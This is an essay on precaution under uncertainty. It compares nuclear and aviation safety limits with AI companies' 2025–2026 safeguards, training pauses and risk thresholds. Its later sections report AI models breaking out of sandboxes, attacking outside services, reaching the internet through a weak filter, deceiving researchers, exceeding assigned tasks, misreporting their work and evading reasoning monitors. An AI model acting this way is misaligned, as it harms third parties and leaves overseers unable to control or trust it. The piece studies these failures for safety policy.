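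These measures have drawbacks beyond the price of the equipment. The rule requires a second person at every task, and in the mid-1970s screening removed about 5,000 people a year, roughly 4% of those certified for nuclear work. Commanders worried most that a lock would stop them from firing in a war. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress had seen how lightly some of them were guarded, so the locks were also meant to protect against sane thieves and unreliable allies. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later claimed that the launch codes for Minuteman missiles had been all zeros for years, which would have made the lock nearly useless, but the Air Force denied it.

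The military set numerical limits for accidents. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman explains the criterion used in a report from Sandia, a weapons laboratory. The expected number of Americans killed each year by accidental explosions should be no higher than the number killed by natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. If disasters kill 500 people a year and an explosion would kill 100,000, the highest acceptable probability of an explosion is 500 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 200 a year. In *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman applies the criterion to nuclear terrorism, without necessarily accepting it, and gets a limit of 0.5% a year.

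Most people would consider a limit of 1 in 200 far too lax. A comparison with hurricanes is also an odd way to decide how carefully to store bombs, because it ignores the cost of making them safer. In 1968 the Defense Department adopted much stricter limits. The chance that faulty parts would cause a nuclear explosion in normal conditions had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, and the chance in an accident such as a fire had to be below one in a million.

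These limits covered parts, fires and crashes, but not a guard who lost his mind, because engineers can heat a switch until it fails but can't test a guard that way. Even the risk of accidents "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", someone at a weapons laboratory wrote, according to a safety history obtained by the National Security Archive. The two-person rule has no end date, and would lose its purpose only if the weapons went away or no single person could set one off.

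### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. They based the figure on the accident record, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed an aircraft might have a hundred potential failures of this kind, so they divided one in 10 million by a hundred to get the limit for each.

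The standard therefore accepts some crashes. Airlines worldwide fly very roughly 100 million hours a year, so a type of failure that occurs exactly as often as the limit allows would cause about one crash every ten years if every aircraft were susceptible to it.

No one can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so designers use redundancy to argue that it meets the figure. If a control system fails once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft has three that fail independently, the chance of losing all three in a given hour is one in a billion. Regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure seems. This rule is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability.

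Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate systems can still understate the risk, because one event may disable them all. In 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which were separate but ran close together through the tail. The crew had almost no control left, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

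Redundancy costs money and adds weight to every flight, but the designers know when they have done enough. A regulator that required them to rule out every conceivable failure would never certify an aircraft. Redundancy is harder to achieve in software because copies of a program share its mistakes. Regulators mostly don't ask for a failure probability for software, but require stricter development and checking the worse the consequences of an error would be. The standard for aircraft systems also gives no probability that the pilot is sane. In 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane, killing everyone on board.

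### AI companies acting without proof of danger

AI companies have taken several precautions since 2025. They describe them in similar language, but the precautions address different doubts. A company may not know what a system can do, or it may know that but doubt whether the system will behave as intended.

| Decision | Main doubt | What would end or relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Ability | A finding that the model is below the danger threshold |
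| OpenAI's biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Ability | A finding that the model is below the danger threshold |
| OpenAI's controls on Astra, August 2026 | Ability at first, then also behaviour | Work resumes once it meets the new security requirements |
| OpenAI's training pauses, summer and September 2026 | Behaviour | Repairs and tests that satisfy the company |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Behaviour | A later model that meets the company's bar for release |

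Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the third level's safeguards are meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop people from stealing them. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company released Opus 4 at this level and the less capable Sonnet 4 at the level below.

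Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 could give dangerous help to someone making, for example, a biological weapon, but it hadn't found that the model could do so. A discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company calling its decision to apply third-level safeguards "precautionary and provisional". A commenter there was slightly confused about how a model that has reached the third level differs from one that the company only treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, so the difference matters only if later tests can move a model back to a lower level. Anthropic released its next major model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under the same safeguards that September, so the provisional step had become normal practice.

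The measures included filters that block certain questions about weapons, and a requirement that two people approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The approval requirement resembles the nuclear two-person rule, except that the untrustworthy insider here is an employee. Anthropic's researchers had tested an earlier version of the filters, which increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and made it refuse slightly more harmless questions.

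OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this ability. It had been preparing since June, when its models were approaching that level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

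That 2026 document is about Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. One way to reach this level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, so most of the burden fell on its own researchers.

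By 1 September the model's ability was no longer in doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model met the Critical threshold. It had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI distinguished the danger that criminals might use Astra for attacks from the danger that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had asked for. The colleague is worried only about the second, but the 2025 safeguards mainly addressed the first.

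The two doubts combine in a simple way. For harm that a system does on its own initiative:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(gets past safeguards, if it tries)

Suppose the last two probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the system can do the harm, the total is 1 in 10 million. Once the company knows that the system can do it, the total rises to 1 in 100,000. The system is no more likely to act irrationally than before, but a safeguard is now worth a hundred times as much. This makes sense of OpenAI's position in September, when it called Astra its most aligned model so far and also gave it the strictest controls.

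OpenAI's evidence about behaviour was encouraging but limited. Testers gave models very hard security tasks, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of these tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The usual doubts about a clean test record still apply.

### The training pauses

By then OpenAI had already stopped some training because of what its agents had done. They attacked Hugging Face in July, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they had also broken into four other services. The danger behind these pauses had already been observed, so describing it as one that OpenAI "cannot rule out" would greatly understate it.

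OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It used the time to isolate its research computers more thoroughly and extend its monitoring. The network controls were designed so that no single breach would let a system reach the internet, much like the aviation rule against single failures. The largest run restarted on 28 August.

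OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gives is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If the monitored work costs $100 million, the monitoring costs $20 million. If monitoring halves the chance of a $10 billion disaster, it breaks even when that chance would otherwise be 1 in 250. That is high compared with the probability needed to justify the hospital's copy. But monitoring also catches ordinary cheating in training, which a developer would want to know about anyway.

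The new defences had a small failure on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an internal model exploited a weak filter to consult a chatbot on the internet while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. OpenAI again paused training, along with internal use of its most advanced models. The incident was fairly harmless, since the model didn't identify the person, but a model that can reach the internet for this purpose could also do so for others.

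This pause lasted 11 days. To decide whether to end it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded agents could not "trivially exploit" any of these to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. After repairs, training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

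The company both wrote that test and judged the result. The word "trivially" leaves room for routes that take some effort, and Exame reports that OpenAI admits future models may find other gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they hadn't verified this.

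### A model held back, and its successor

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* gives a milder account from OpenAI, quoting Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some ways but fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

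This decision was about behaviour and needed no argument from tiny probabilities, because a model that misreports its work is a worse product even if it never does anything catastrophic. The decision caused a delay of about seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

Outsiders can't easily tell what had improved. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the new model's system card, which rates it about level with the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. That resembles one of the faults that got GPT-6.1 cancelled. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since the quoted passages compare it only with GPT-6. But OpenAI hasn't published a score that a model must reach, so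 readers can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, though he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch some attempts for now. A safeguard that removed nine-tenths of the risk from one model may remove much less from the next, so a company can't assume its old value of *f* applies to a new system.

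### When the precaution becomes expensive

By late November 2026, OpenAI's longest halt to a major training run had lasted weeks. A pause without a known end is a much bigger sacrifice. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to such a pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

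Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety plans and regular reports on risk.

A pause can increase the total risk if it creates a countervailing risk larger than the one it removes. Suppose a company's next system has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a six-month pause would cut that to 5 in 10,000. If a reckless rival takes the lead in the meantime and adds 10 in 10,000, the pause makes a catastrophe more likely. If the rival adds only 1 in 10,000, the pause still lowers the risk by 4 in 10,000. Whether to pause therefore depends on a guess about how much risk the rival would add, and the company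 making that guess earns more if the guess is high.

Critics answered that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back, because a company needs no pledge to take easy precautions. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he understood the change but worried that danger might now grow gradually, without any single moment that alarmed people. Critics had already complained in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company was weakening its commitments.

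The old pledge told competitors and governments in advance what Anthropic would do, and breaking it would have been embarrassing. The critics seem right that the new policy can't do the same. Yet Anthropic could easily rewrite the pledge, so it was never much like the lock on a warhead. If the reason for continuing is that others will continue, the remedy has to bind them too, which no company can do alone.

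The headline about voluntary pauses was too strong, since OpenAI paused twice within the following seven months. A company can evidently stop without a fixed pledge when its systems have just attacked somebody and the repairs take a few weeks, but that is weak evidence that it would stop for a danger that nobody has observed and that might take years to fix. In September, OpenAI promised to respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping, whenever going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", but it left itself to decide which risks are unacceptable.

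### Putting a number on "unacceptable"

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung addressed that question in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Most companies use capability thresholds, such as the Critical level in cybersecurity, which specify what a model must not be able to do without stronger safeguards. A risk threshold limits the risk itself. For example, a company could require that a model raise by no more than a given number of percentage points the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

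Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds, because people care about harm rather than test scores. But risk thresholds are harder to apply, since nobody can estimate the risks reliably. They recommend that companies use a risk threshold to set the capability threshold, then rely mainly on the capability threshold to make decisions. They add that regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

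Suppose a regulator allows a model to cause 1 expected death a year through cyberattacks on hospitals, and a successful attack would kill 20 people. The model may then add at most one successful attack every 20 years on average. If 100 criminals a year would try, the model must not raise each one's chance of success by more than 1 in 2,000. Testers can at least look for an ability that would exceed that limit. The figure of 100 is a guess, but stating it lets someone who knows more about criminals correct it.

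Later proposals have kept this mixture. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman et al., 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for what tests miss. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define their risk tiers in advance, mainly by capability, and to leave a safety margin too. Price's suggested limit of one in 10 million, borrowed from aviation, is much bolder, and no available test could show that an AI system met such a limit for extinction.

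A single limit can also conflict with the break-even rule, because a $100 precaution may be worth taking even when the risk is below the limit, while a ruinously expensive one may not be worth taking when the risk is just above it. British safety regulators deal with this by using two limits. For members of the public, they generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as low enough to need no further action. In between, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. A neglect threshold in decision theory treats risks below it as zero, but regulators use their lower limit only to decide when to stop looking for improvements.

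### When to stop

"Cannot rule out" has no such lower figure. It was true of Astra in August, it is true of a pocket calculator if the standard is strict enough, and more testing never makes it false. The phrase does little harm as a reason to investigate, because an investigation ends, but an institution that uses it as a reason to halt needs to state what evidence would be enough to start again.

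A company could, for instance, resume training after the model completes 3,000 varied tests without attacking the surrounding system. If the model does attack it, the company would make a repair and restart the count. By the rule of three, a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tests would have only a 5% chance of passing, while one that misbehaves once in 10,000 would have a 74% chance. It is better for the company to debate whether those odds are right before it knows the result. This procedure would still fail against a model that can tell when it is being tested, so the company would also need other evidence.

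OpenAI did adopt a rule of this kind for alarms during training. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The rule counts doubt against continuing, but it covers a specific event and sets a fixed time limit, so staff don't have to prove that the system is rational.

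The incident of 20 September shows how such a rule can fail. According to Exame, the monitors flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half more hours. People expected an automatic shutdown that never came, and in the confusion nobody stopped the run by hand.
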